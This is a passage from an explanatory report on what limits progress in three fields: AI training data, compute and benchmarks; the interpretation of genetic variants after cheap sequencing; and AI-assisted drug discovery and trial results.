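The second row roughly matches the size of GPT-4's training run, according to outside estimates that Villalobos and colleagues cite. The number of tokens needed grows with the square root of computing, so a hundred times as much computing needs only ten times as much text. Even so, they expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. Because datasets were growing 2.4-fold a year, doubling the stock would delay this by only about ten months. Adding private posts and messages could bring the raw stock to 3,000 trillion tokens, but this would delay the limit by only a year and a half and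 would gravely violate users' privacy.

The date also depends on how developers divide their computing between model size and training text. A smaller model costs less to run, so a company with many users may train one on far more than 20 tokens per weight. Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights at nearly 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, and Patel and Han write that this now happens with some frontier models. At 100 times the ratio, 5 × 10²⁶ operations would train a model of about 200 billion weights on 410 trillion tokens, the entire effective stock. The text could therefore run out with a hundredth of the computing in the table's last row.

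### Repetition, synthetic data and better filtering

One way developers can get more from the same text is to repeat it. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which repeating data, or adding computer code, made up for the loss of as much as 75% of the text. The model learns less from each further pass, so repetition is a good substitute for new text at first but eventually adds almost nothing.

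Paying ten million people to type 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, but would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Language models can produce text much more cheaply. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, which is more than the 41 trillion in the table's third row. But models trained repeatedly on synthetic data from other models can drift towards uniform and unrealistic text, although mixing in human writing reduces the problem.

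Better filtering has probably contributed more. Patel and Han trained small models with public recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer text cut the computing needed 12-fold and the newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. They suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. Strict filtering can also leave so little text that a large model has to repeat it dozens of times. Most of the collections they used were selections from the same archive of web pages, so the improvements came from choosing better pages from a finite stock.

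It is harder to tell whether a shortage of text has slowed progress yet. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that progress in 2025 would have been faster with more good web text, but that new techniques, mainly reinforcement learning, kept up the overall pace. This is an informed opinion, since nobody can observe what would have happened with more text. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) still expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress after 2028.

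### Tasks that a program can check, 2024 onward

Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own attempts. For example, a model might write 16 solutions to a mathematics problem with a known answer. A program marks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This gives the model new training material without anyone writing a solution. Developers used this method to train reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that the shift to reasoning models was comparable to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although each answer costs much more to produce.

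The scarce input has changed from text to checkable tasks that cover the right skills. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem 16 times and learns nothing if all the attempts fail or all succeed. Useful problems have to be difficult but possible, so the supply shrinks as the model improves. Forethought notes that skills learned this way still generalise only to a limited extent, so developers may need separate tasks for each kind of work.

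Developers now pay for tasks on which to train their models. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments, for instance to teach a model to use a web browser or to build financial models in Excel. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to produce demonstrations. This spending is good evidence that developers value such tasks highly. Patel also sees it as a sign of weakness in the models, because a system that learned the way people do would pick up these skills on the job.

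Forethought is more optimistic about the supply of tasks, since setting a hard problem and checking the answer is usually easier than solving it. AI systems could therefore write tasks above their level, though Forethought expects this to be harder than drawing on human experts' knowledge. Mathematics and programming suit the method best because a program can check an answer within seconds. Chan and colleagues point out that feedback may be slower, noisier and more expensive in fields such as biology.

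### Chips, memory and electricity

None of these methods reduces the need for chips, and reinforcement learning adds to it, because the model has to write all those attempts. The B200 described earlier can do 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second and uses 1,000 watts. At 40% of that speed, a 100-day training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations needs about 64,000 chips and 64 megawatts. The run that would use up the stock of text, at 5 × 10²⁸ operations, needs 6.4 million chips and, not counting cooling, 6.4 gigawatts, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors. Better chips and shorter number formats would lower these figures. But on this arithmetic, developers who kept to the Chinchilla ratio would run seriously short of electricity at about the same time as they ran out of text.

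Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that American grids were already struggling to meet demand from data centres, and that new transmission capacity often takes many years, partly because it needs approvals. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and wider economic growth as things that may constrain computing in future. Chan and colleagues report that AI companies are already spending more, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. These are signs of strain, but they don't measure how much faster AI would improve with another gigawatt. One company may also be short of power while another is short of chips.

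Memory is also in short supply. Micron, one of the three large manufacturers, estimates that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon wafer per byte as ordinary memory, so every stack sold for an AI chip leaves less capacity for phones and laptops. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so that it could supply larger customers in faster-growing markets. Micron was evidently short of capacity, but its decision doesn't show whether memory or processors limited how many AI systems companies could build.

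The memory on each chip matters in training too. Gholami and colleagues found that the largest language models grew 410-fold every two years between 2018 and 2022, while the memory on a single chip only doubled. They estimate the largest model a chip can train by dividing the chip's memory in bytes by six. By that measure, the model with 2 trillion weights in the table needs about 90 H200 chips to hold one copy, and those chips have to exchange results constantly over their slow connections. Gholami and colleagues also noticed that researchers tended to design new models to fit on a single chip, so memory has influenced which ideas researchers tried.

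### Tests that are too easy

Developers also need to know whether a new model is better than the last one. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. By May 2026 the best models had reached 16 hours, and METR warned that month that its estimates above that length were unreliable with its current set of tasks. Chan and colleagues estimate that since 2023 models have progressed from tasks that take experts seconds to tasks that take them hours or days.

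Harder tests are expensive because people have to do them first. Setting a human benchmark for 20 tasks of 40 hours each, with three people attempting each task, would take 2,400 hours of paid expert work, more than a year for one person. A new model might then master the whole set within months. Companies still have some hard tests of their own. For example, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The shortage is therefore greatest in public tests that let outsiders compare models over time. It limits what people know about progress more directly than it limits progress itself, but a developer that can't measure an improvement will also find it harder to choose between research ideas.

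### Did the limits take turns?

The neat sequence at the start implies that each remedy had its effect when it appeared. Gundlach and colleagues tested this for language models. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models and removed the improvements one at a time. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the transformer, reduced the computing needed only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so some of the improvements overlapped. Even with a generous allowance for innovations they didn't test, the total stayed below 100-fold.

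The explanation they propose is that the largest improvements grow with the amount of computing. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's loss falls faster as computing increases. To reach a fairly high loss, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM, but to reach a lower one it needed 29 times less. Extended along the same lines, the advantage is about 77-fold at 2017 budgets and more than 350-fold at 2023 budgets. The full account for 2023 is

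352 (transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla rule) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

On a logarithmic scale, which treats each tenfold gain as equal, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule make up 88% of the total. The remaining gap between 3,400 and 22,000 could come from better data, other innovations or errors in the extrapolation. The largest transformer tested had 29 million weights, which corresponds to about 10¹⁷ operations under the Chinchilla rule, so the extrapolation extends the trend by a factor of more than 100,000. The evidence is weaker for the LSTM than for the transformer, because few researchers have studied how best to enlarge LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap between the two.

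If the result is even roughly right, progress after 2017 depended on algorithms and computing together, and neither can be singled out as the limit. The transformer was far more useful in 2023 than when Google published it, mostly because developers had more computing to use with it. At a scale of 10¹⁶ operations, all the algorithmic progress of the period may amount to only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over ten years. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, one of the ImageNet winners, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research, 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and the years from 2026 another age of research. These labels describe how researchers spent their time, but much of the benefit of the research done before 2020 arrived only during the age of scaling.

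Patel and Han call the gains from better data and better model design mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. Measured in computing, however, the newest recipe and the newest text together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would have given 44-fold. At this small scale, better data seems to have partly replaced better design, so neither can have been a strict bottleneck for the other. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress might be better data, and that much of the rest might come from a few innovations whose value grows with scale.

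The measured pace of progress even depends on which model is used as the baseline. Suppose developers keep training the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer with more computing power every year. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

Gains that depend on scale are also hard to find in advance. A laboratory that could run only small experiments would have measured the transformer's advantage as about eightfold and might have ranked it with several lesser improvements. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may perform worse than existing ones in small trials but better in large ones, so researchers with little computing power would reject them.

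## What limited genomics once sequencing was cheap?

The cost of reading DNA has fallen faster than the cost of computing. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked what its sequencing centres spent between 2001 and 2022. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the figures, puts the cost of a human genome, about three billion letters of DNA, at $95 million in September 2001 and around $500 in May 2022, a 190,000-fold fall. If the cost had fallen at the pace of Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip every two years, it would still have been roughly $74,000 in 2022.

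Most of the difference came after January 2008, when the centres switched to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments in parallel. The cost fell from about $3 million to about $750,000 within the year.

Companies have since cut prices further. In February 2026 Illumina (2026) launched a whole-genome product with a list price of $395, including consumables and analysis. In October Ultima Genomics (2026) announced consumables for a $60 genome and said one of its machines could read up to 60,000 genomes a year. These are the makers' own figures, and headline prices can leave out a lot. Bio-IT World's *The Road to the $1,000 Genome* (2010) cites a complaint from David Dooling, of Washington University's genome centre, that the $1,000 target covered only the chemicals and the glass slides on which the machine reads the DNA. NHGRI's figures include staff and equipment, but not the work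 of finding and interpreting a person's genetic differences.

### The $100,000 analysis

In 2010 the geneticist Elaine Mardis asked whether the $1,000 genome would come with a $100,000 analysis. She had heard colleagues describe how they used sequencing to explain patients' diseases. Each case had needed a team of biologists, programmers, pathologists, physicians and counsellors, and she doubted that the cost of such teams would fall as quickly as the cost of sequencing. ddgenome's blog post *Congratulations on reaching the 1000 genome* (2012) called figures like $100,000 preposterous for ordinary patients, and said that people who quoted them were confusing research into a disease with a clinical test.

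A systematic review, *The cost and cost-effectiveness of whole-exome and whole-genome sequencing*, found detailed estimates of £2,114 to £4,423 per genome in 2024 pounds, which include both sequencing and interpretation.

Mardis was right that people's work would not become cheaper as fast as sequencing did. A Norwegian study of tumour tests, *Microcosting Study of Genomic Profiling for Precision Cancer Medicine*, put the cost at $2,944 per sample, of which 35% went on staff, 34% on consumables and 1% on software and data storage. If the consumables were free, the test would still cost about two thirds as much. The laboratory handled only 12 samples a week, so a larger one might spend less on staff per sample. However, *Micro-costing of genetic and genomic testing in oncology* found that many cost studies leave out computer analysis or include it in overheads.

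Some interpretation is now cheap. Human Longevity (2026) sells consumers whole-genome sequencing with AI-interpreted results for $599. The company says the product covers inherited disease risk across more than 10,000 genetic variants, but a person's genome contains millions, and there is little or no information about most of them.

### From raw reads to one variant

Clinical sequencing usually reads each position in the genome about 30 times, producing 90 billion letters in about 600 million fragments of 150 letters each. Software matches every fragment to a reference genome and lists the places where the patient differs from it, typically four to five million. It then sets aside differences that are common in healthy people or unlikely to affect a gene, and ranks the rest by how well they fit the patient's symptoms. This may leave a specialist with anywhere from a handful to a few dozen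 variants.

Nicholas Volker, an American boy born in 2004 with a severe disease of the intestine, was one of the first patients to benefit from sequencing. Slides by Davies summarise his case. He had been through more than 100 operations, costing over $1 million, before his doctors sequenced his exome, the small part of the genome that codes for proteins. The sequencing cost about $75,000 and found 16,000 variants. The team narrowed these down to a single changed letter in a gene called XIAP, which altered one building block of a protein that helps to control the immune system. Laboratory tests on his cells supported the finding. Based on the diagnosis, he received a bone marrow transplant.

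Computers now do most of the steps before the final judgment about a patient's variants. *Implementing whole genome and transcriptome sequencing for cancer patients in routine healthcare* describes a pipeline in which local servers sort the fragments, match them to the reference and list the variants. *Explicable prioritization of genetic variants* describes a program that updates its databases daily, applies the clinical classification rules and ranks the patient's variants. Yet *Cost of exome analysis in patients with intellectual disability*, a French costing for 2018, reports that the process took about nine months from preparing the sample to writing the report.

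The early steps of analysis are easier to automate because all the information they need is in the sample or the reference genome. Deciding whether a variant causes disease requires evidence of what it does in a living person. That evidence comes from other patients, their relatives and laboratory experiments, and it may not exist for a variant that nobody has seen before.

### The rules for a verdict

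Most laboratories interpret genetic variants using rules published by two American professional bodies. In *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants*, Richards, Aziz and colleagues (2015) sort variants into five categories: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. "Likely" means more than 90% certain, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. The rules cover diseases caused mainly by a single gene.

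A laboratory checks the variant against 28 criteria, most of which are rated supporting, moderate, strong or very strong. For example, finding the variant in a sick child but in neither confirmed parent is strong evidence, and its absence from databases of the general population is moderate evidence. One strong item plus one moderate item is enough to classify the variant as likely pathogenic. If the evidence is too weak or contradictory, the variant stays uncertain.

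Most of the specialists whom Richards and colleagues consulted wanted a points system, but the committee thought that points would imply more precision than the science supported. Three years later, Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues, in *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework*, showed that the rules already behaved much like one. Bayes' rule starts with a prior probability that the variant is pathogenic and updates it with each item of evidence. The strength of an item is the factor by which it multiplies the odds. If the items are independent, these factors multiply together:

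probability = (odds factor × prior) / ((odds factor − 1) × prior + 1)

Tavtigian and colleagues found that the rules fitted best if the value for each level of evidence was the square of the value for the level below. They used 2.08 for supporting evidence, 4.33 for moderate, 18.7 for strong and 350 for very strong. Their prior was 0.10, which is reasonable if a laboratory tests a set of relevant genes, finds about ten variants and expects one of them to be the cause.

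One strong and one moderate item then give a factor of 18.7 × 4.33 = 81. The probability is (81 × 0.10) / (80 × 0.10 + 1) = 8.1 / 9 = 0.90, which is the threshold for "likely pathogenic".

| Evidence | Odds factor | Probability of being pathogenic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% |
| One supporting | 2.08 | 19% |
| One moderate | 4.33 | 32% |
| One strong | 18.7 | 68% |
| One strong, one moderate | 81 | 90% |
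| Two strong | 350 | 97.5% |
| One strong, three moderate | 1,514 | 99.4% |

Of the 18 combinations in the rules, 16 fitted this scheme, although the committee hadn't considered Bayes' rule when it wrote them. One exception was two strong items, which the rules classify as pathogenic although their combined probability of 97.5% is below the 99% that Tavtigian and colleagues required. The other was one very strong and one moderate item, which the rules classify as only likely pathogenic although their combined probability is 99.4%.

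The answer also depends on the prior. Suppose a laboratory sequences healthy people, and only one in a hundred of the variants it examines is pathogenic. The same strong and moderate items of evidence then give a 45% probability that a variant is pathogenic. Cheap sequencing encourages people without symptoms to have their genomes sequenced, so laboratories examine more variants with a low prior, which need more evidence to classify.

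By spring 2026, a revision was under way but had not replaced the 2015 rules. In March, Biesecker, Rehm and colleagues (2026) still called version 4 "forthcoming" in *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*. ClinGen, a consortium that maintains expert guidance on genes and variants, labels its calculator for the new rules a draft that is not for clinical use. Version 4 keeps the five categories and adds the points that the committee had rejected. In a scheme that Tavtigian and two colleagues derived from the odds, supporting, moderate and strong items are worth 1, 2 and 4 points. In his slides, Laner (2026) lists 0 to 5 points as uncertain, so one strong and one moderate item would still be just enough to leave that category.

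Using points still requires judgement about whether an item of evidence qualifies. *Performance of ACMG/AMP variant interpretation guidelines among nine laboratories* (Amendola, 2016) reported a trial of the 2015 rules on 99 variants. Nine variants went to all the laboratories, and each of the others went to three. The laboratories initially agreed on the category for only 34% of the variants, but agreed on 71% after discussing their differences.

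### Variants of uncertain significance

ClinVar, the main public database of classifications of genetic variants, held more than three million variants by late 2024, and "uncertain significance" was the largest category. In 2023 Chen and colleagues reported that about 41% of some 1.7 million people tested for inherited disease had at least one uncertain variant. The number per person rose as laboratories tested more genes.

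Few uncertain variants are resolved quickly. Laboratories had reclassified only about 7% of those in the study, after an average of two and a half years, and about 80% of the reclassified variants turned out to be benign or likely benign. That share may not hold for all uncertain variants, because laboratories reclassify the ones for which new evidence appears, and evidence that a variant is too common to cause a rare disease is relatively easy to collect.

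That evidence is hardest to find for people whose ancestors are poorly represented in the databases, and laboratories give uncertain results more often to patients of non-European ancestry. Suppose one in 500 people in some population carries a harmless variant. If a database includes only 200 people from that population, there is a two-in-three chance that none of them carries it. If none does, the variant will look rare, and under the rules, rarity is evidence that a variant causes disease. With 20,000 people, the database would contain about 40 carriers, and the laboratory could probably dismiss the variant at once. In this case more sequencing does relieve the limit, provided it includes people from poorly represented populations.

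Better rules for interpreting variants reduce uncertainty less than might be expected. *Improving genetic diagnosis by disease-specific, ACMG/AMP variant interpretation guidelines for hearing loss* classified 169 variants under the 2015 rules and again under a version written for hearing loss. The number classified as pathogenic rose from 22 to 50, largely because variants previously classified as "likely pathogenic" were upgraded, but the number classified as uncertain fell only from 83 to 77.

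Sharing and reusing existing evidence also helps. The British guidelines, ACGS (2024), report that laboratories in England's National Health Service must now submit their variants to ClinVar. *Bayesian Integration of Tumor Mutational Signatures and Somatic Features Refines Pathogenicity Assessment* uses tumour data that hospitals already collect to reassess uncertain variants in DNA repair genes. But most possible variants are so rare that waiting for enough patients would take decades, so researchers have tried to produce the evidence themselves.

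### Testing thousands of variants at once

Researchers used to test variants one at a time in the laboratory, usually after finding them in a patient. In 2018 researchers at the University of Washington tested almost 4,000 variants of BRCA1, a gene in which harmful variants greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. They used a line of human cells that dies without a working copy of the gene. They used gene editing to introduce nearly every possible single-letter change in the most important parts of BRCA1, so that different cells carried different variants. They sequenced the mixture after a few days and again about a week later. Variants that broke the gene had largely disappeared by then, because the cells carrying them had died.

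The results agreed almost perfectly with established classifications of known variants. They also identified more than 400 amino acid changes that stopped the protein working. The method depends on cheap sequencing because the researchers had to count thousands of variants in each mixture. In 2025 another team did the same for nearly 7,000 variants in a crucial part of the related gene BRCA2. The team could classify about nine in ten as benign, pathogenic or likely to be one or the other by combining the results with other evidence.

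Each gene needs a suitable test, however, and many genes don't affect whether a cell survives in a dish. Richards and colleagues warn that a test may measure only one of a protein's functions, or measure it under conditions unlike those in the body. Laboratories also have to check the test against variants whose effects they already know. *Recommendations for application of the functional evidence PS3/BS3 criterion* (Brnich, Abou Tayoun and colleagues, 2019) requires at least 11 such variants before a result can count as moderate evidence without a fuller statistical analysis. A rarely studied gene may have fewer than 11 variants with known effects.

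Even a strong result by itself only raises the probability that a variant causes disease from 10% to 68%, which leaves the variant uncertain. A strong result in the other direction lowers it to 0.6%, so these tests can rule out a variant more easily than they can show that it causes disease.

### How much a prediction counts

Predictions are faster and cheaper still. In 2023 Google DeepMind released AlphaMissense, an AI model that scored all 71 million possible changes of a single building block in human proteins. It labelled 32% likely pathogenic and 57% likely benign, leaving 11% uncertain. DeepMind's AlphaGenome (2025) takes in up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how changes, including those outside protein-coding regions, affect gene activity. Evo 2 (2025), from the Arc Institute, was trained on DNA from all branches of life. Its developers reported more than 90% accuracy in separating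 harmful from harmless BRCA1 variants. Illumina's *Introducing SpliceAI2* reports that the company's new model, which predicts how cells cut and join the copies they make of genes, beats the alternatives on every measure tested.

Under the 2015 rules, a computer prediction is only supporting evidence, enough to raise the probability that a variant is harmful from 10% to 19%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.1. That was a fair weight for the programs of the time, which Richards and colleagues describe as 65% to 80% accurate on known disease variants. If a program is equally accurate on harmful and harmless variants, its prediction multiplies the odds by 1.9 at 65% accuracy and by 4 at 80%.

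A model's accuracy on a test set can also overstate how reliable it will be in a clinic where pathogenic variants are rarer. Suppose half the variants in a test set are pathogenic, and the model is right 90% of the time when it calls a variant pathogenic. Its call then multiplies the odds that a variant is pathogenic by 9. In a clinic where only one variant in ten is pathogenic, the same call gives a probability of 50%.

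The rules count predictions only once, however many programs agree, because many programs use the same information, such as how little a position has changed during evolution. If a laboratory counted six programs as independent supporting items, their combined factor would be 2.08⁶, or 81. That would be enough to classify the variant as likely pathogenic even if no one had observed its effect in a patient or a cell.

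Damage to a protein also does not always cause disease. Richards and colleagues give the example of MYH7, a heart muscle gene. Some variants that alter its protein cause the heart wall to thicken, but a variant that disables one copy of the gene would not count as a cause of the disease on that evidence alone. A program could correctly predict that such a variant destroys the protein, but a doctor would be wrong to treat that prediction as a diagnosis.

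Computational predictions have gained weight as evidence as the programs have improved. In 2022 ClinGen researchers tested how well several predictors separated known disease-causing variants from harmless ones, and concluded that the most extreme scores from some of them could count as strong evidence. Later work reached the same conclusion about AlphaMissense. But a strong prediction alone leaves a 68% probability that the variant causes disease. The rules also cap the combined weight of purely computational evidence, according to *OtoVCE*, which describes a 2026 system that adds a language model to the classification of hearing-loss variants.

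Predictions are most useful together with other evidence. A strong laboratory result and a supporting prediction give a probability of 81%, just short of the threshold, but a strong result and a strong prediction give 97.5%. This calculation assumes that the result and the prediction are independent, which they are not if the developers trained the model on the same laboratory data. Data kept out of training can be used to test the model, so large laboratory experiments become more valuable as predictors improve.

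### After a clear verdict

Even when sequencing gives a clear result, someone has to explain it to the patient. *Should Scotland provide genome-wide sequencing for the diagnosis of rare developmental disorders?* puts the cost of one appointment with a consultant geneticist at £396, several times the price of Ultima's $60 genome. If each of the 60,000 genomes that Ultima's machine can read in a year needed only one hour of a specialist's time, the work would occupy about 35 full-time specialists. *The clinical utility and costs of whole-genome sequencing*, a study of inherited cancer risk, also includes the cost of counselling before and after the test and of meetings where several specialists discuss a result.

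Someone also has to pay for what follows sequencing. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The $100 genome* (2023) reports that interpretation and counselling often cost several thousand dollars and that American insurers don't always cover them. It also cites studies in which nearly 12% of healthy people who had their genomes sequenced learned of a raised risk of a disease that doctors could monitor, treat or prevent. For these people, the benefit depends on years of scans or preventive care that cost far more than the sequencing.

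Treatment is often the hardest limit. Volker's diagnosis was so valuable because bone marrow transplants already existed. Davies also describes a boy called Adam, whose family had searched for 11 years for the cause of his muscle disease. Boston Children's Hospital included his genome in a contest that drew 30 teams, and the cause turned out to be mutations in the titin gene. The diagnosis ended the search and could help relatives who were planning children, but no approved drug could correct the disease. Most rare genetic diseases also lack such a drug, and any new one would have to pass clinical trials.

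## Why did cheaper ways of finding molecules not yield more medicines?

Drugs for rare genetic diseases are still scarce, even though companies can make and test candidate molecules far more cheaply than before. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, list some of the gains. In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year. The labour needed to work out a protein's structure with X-rays fell a thousandfold over fifty years. From the mid-1990s, the cost of testing a library of molecules against a protein fell tenfold.

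Over the same decades, drugs became much more expensive to develop. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues counted the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars the industry spent on research. The number had halved about every nine years since 1950, a hundredfold fall over sixty years. They called this Eroom's law, spelling the "Moore" in Moore's law backwards.

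Researchers have given four explanations. First, a new drug has to compete with every good drug already on sale, many of them now cheap, much as a new band would struggle if all the Beatles' records were free. Second, regulators ask for more evidence after each safety scandal and rarely ask for less later. Third, companies hired more people and started more projects than they needed. Fourth, the industry overestimated how much basic science and mass screening would improve a molecule's chances in patients. The first three can raise the cost of a drug even while discovery improves, but the fourth implies that much of the improvement in discovery made no difference to patients.

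The decline in approvals per dollar stopped around 2010. In an essay for the OECD, Scannell describes a modest upturn since then and links it to drugs that each suit fewer patients. The number of new drugs approved also varies from year to year, with 53 in 2020 and 37 in 2022. A drug for a rare cancer counts as much as one for high blood pressure, so a rise in approvals per dollar doesn't necessarily mean that the money is producing greater health benefits.

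### More candidates or a better test?

Companies can't try thousands of molecules in patients, so they choose among them with cheaper tests on proteins, cells and animals. Scannell and Bosley define a test's predictive validity as how closely its ranking of molecules matches their ranking in patients. They measure it as a correlation, where 1 means the rankings agree perfectly and 0 means the test is useless.

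Suppose that test scores and true benefits both follow a bell curve, and a company takes only the top thousandth of molecules into trials. Those molecules score on average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean. Their average true benefit, also in standard deviations, is

true benefit = correlation × test score

With a correlation of 0.4, that is 0.4 × 3.37 = 1.35. The company can now either screen ten times as many molecules and take only the top ten-thousandth, or find a slightly better test. The last column assumes that a molecule must be among the best 1% to succeed.

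| Correlation | Molecules screened for each one chosen | Average true benefit | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 1.35 | 14% |
| 0.4 | 10,000 | 1.58 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1.68 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 1.98 | 35% |

Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 helps slightly more than screening ten times as many molecules. To get the same average benefit with the old test, the company would have to screen about 29,000 molecules for each one it chose. Scannell and Bosley suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider a tenfold increase in screening a large achievement and a 0.1 difference in correlation too small to notice.

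Screening more molecules helps more when the test better predicts benefit in patients. Screening ten times as many adds 0.53 to the average benefit when the correlation between test results and patient benefit is 0.9, but only 0.06 when it is 0.1. Adding further tests can help, but a second test that mostly repeats the first and poorly predicts benefit in patients can lower the success rate.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that good tests become less useful once they have led to effective drugs. A drug that kills bacteria in a dish will often kill them in a patient, so researchers found many antibiotics, and those infections became less urgent to study. Research moved to diseases such as Alzheimer's, where success in mice has been a poor guide to success in people. The average correlation between test results and results in patients could therefore have fallen enough to cancel out huge gains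 in screening. They think the upturn in approvals came partly from drugs for cancers and rare diseases with simple genetic causes, for which better tests exist.

This would explain Eroom's law, but it remains a hypothesis. Nobody has measured how the correlations changed over sixty years, and measuring them would require giving patients many molecules that had failed the tests. In the model, though, a small fall in validity is enough to explain the law.

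### What AlphaFold changed

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold made another step much faster: finding a protein's shape. Most drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, so designers want to know the protein's shape, which could take months or years to find by experiment. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments, and by 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

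Drug designers could then start work on proteins whose structure nobody had measured. In 2023, researchers at Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to design drugs, reported doing this for a protein linked to liver cancer. They started from AlphaFold's predicted structure and within 30 days, after making only seven molecules, found one that bound to the protein. It bound weakly, so they had to design more molecules to improve the binding.

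A protein's predicted shape is most useful when the protein keeps that shape. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* gives the example of rentosertib, Insilico's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Structure prediction could support the drug's design because the target protein mostly holds one shape that a drug can bind, and because chemists tested the resulting molecules in the laboratory.

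AlphaFold also can't predict whether blocking a protein will help a patient. In Scannell and Bosley's terms, it supplies more and better-fitting molecules but does little to raise the correlation between how well a molecule fits the protein and whether it cures the disease. The Nobel laureate chemist Michael Levitt has said there are good computer models of proteins but none of patients, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). He added that he wouldn't be surprised if Phase III results became predictable within five years.

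Some AI companies are working on validity directly. Owkin, in Paris, starts with data from patients instead of animals. Its head of product, Jonas Béal, says in R&D World's *Only 10% of drugs that enter clinical trials get approved* that ideas are fairly cheap to find but can be slow and expensive to validate.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

Phase I trials check safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase II looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and Phase III compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000. If AI mainly produces molecules with fewer safety and dosing problems, its drugs should do well in Phase I but no better than usual in Phase II, which tests whether they work.

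The early results weakly support that prediction. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase I. ProMarket reports a sample of about two dozen molecules and a Phase II success rate of about 40%. Only ten molecules had finished Phase II, and four successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

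Whether 40% is a good success rate depends on the comparison. ProMarket calls it ordinary for the industry, while the data firm PitchBook compares it with an average of 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. The baseline for Phase I also varies, from PitchBook's 40% to 65% to the FDA's figure of about 70%, reproduced in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Using the FDA's figure would make the advantage much smaller.

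PitchBook expects AI to raise a drug's overall chance of approval from about 8% to 18%. More than half of that improvement comes from Phase I. If AI drugs succeeded in Phase II at the ordinary rate of 29%, the overall chance would be about 13%. PYMNTS later reported in *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* that 45% of AI companies' drugs advance from Phase II, again on limited data. Advancing is partly a business decision, so it isn't quite the same as succeeding.

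More results are on the way. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 AI-enabled treatments that had entered human trials, of which 60 had completed Phase I. Some AI-discovered drugs have failed, including Verge Genomics's drug for the nerve disease ALS, which never got beyond an early trial, according to Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026).

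Rentosertib is the most closely watched case because Insilico says AI both identified the target and designed the molecule. The Phase IIa trial assigned 71 patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more than at the start, while those on placebo lost 20.3. This is encouraging because lung capacity normally declines in pulmonary fibrosis, but each group had only about 18 patients. A Phase III trial began treating patients in September 2026.

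Two other drugs have got further, but neither is a clear test of AI drug discovery. Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine succeeded in Phase III in 2026. AI chooses which features of each patient's tumour the vaccine should target, so the trial is stronger evidence for using AI as part of a treatment than for using it to discover drugs. The FDA is expected to decide on zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, in early 2027. Its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered by AI.

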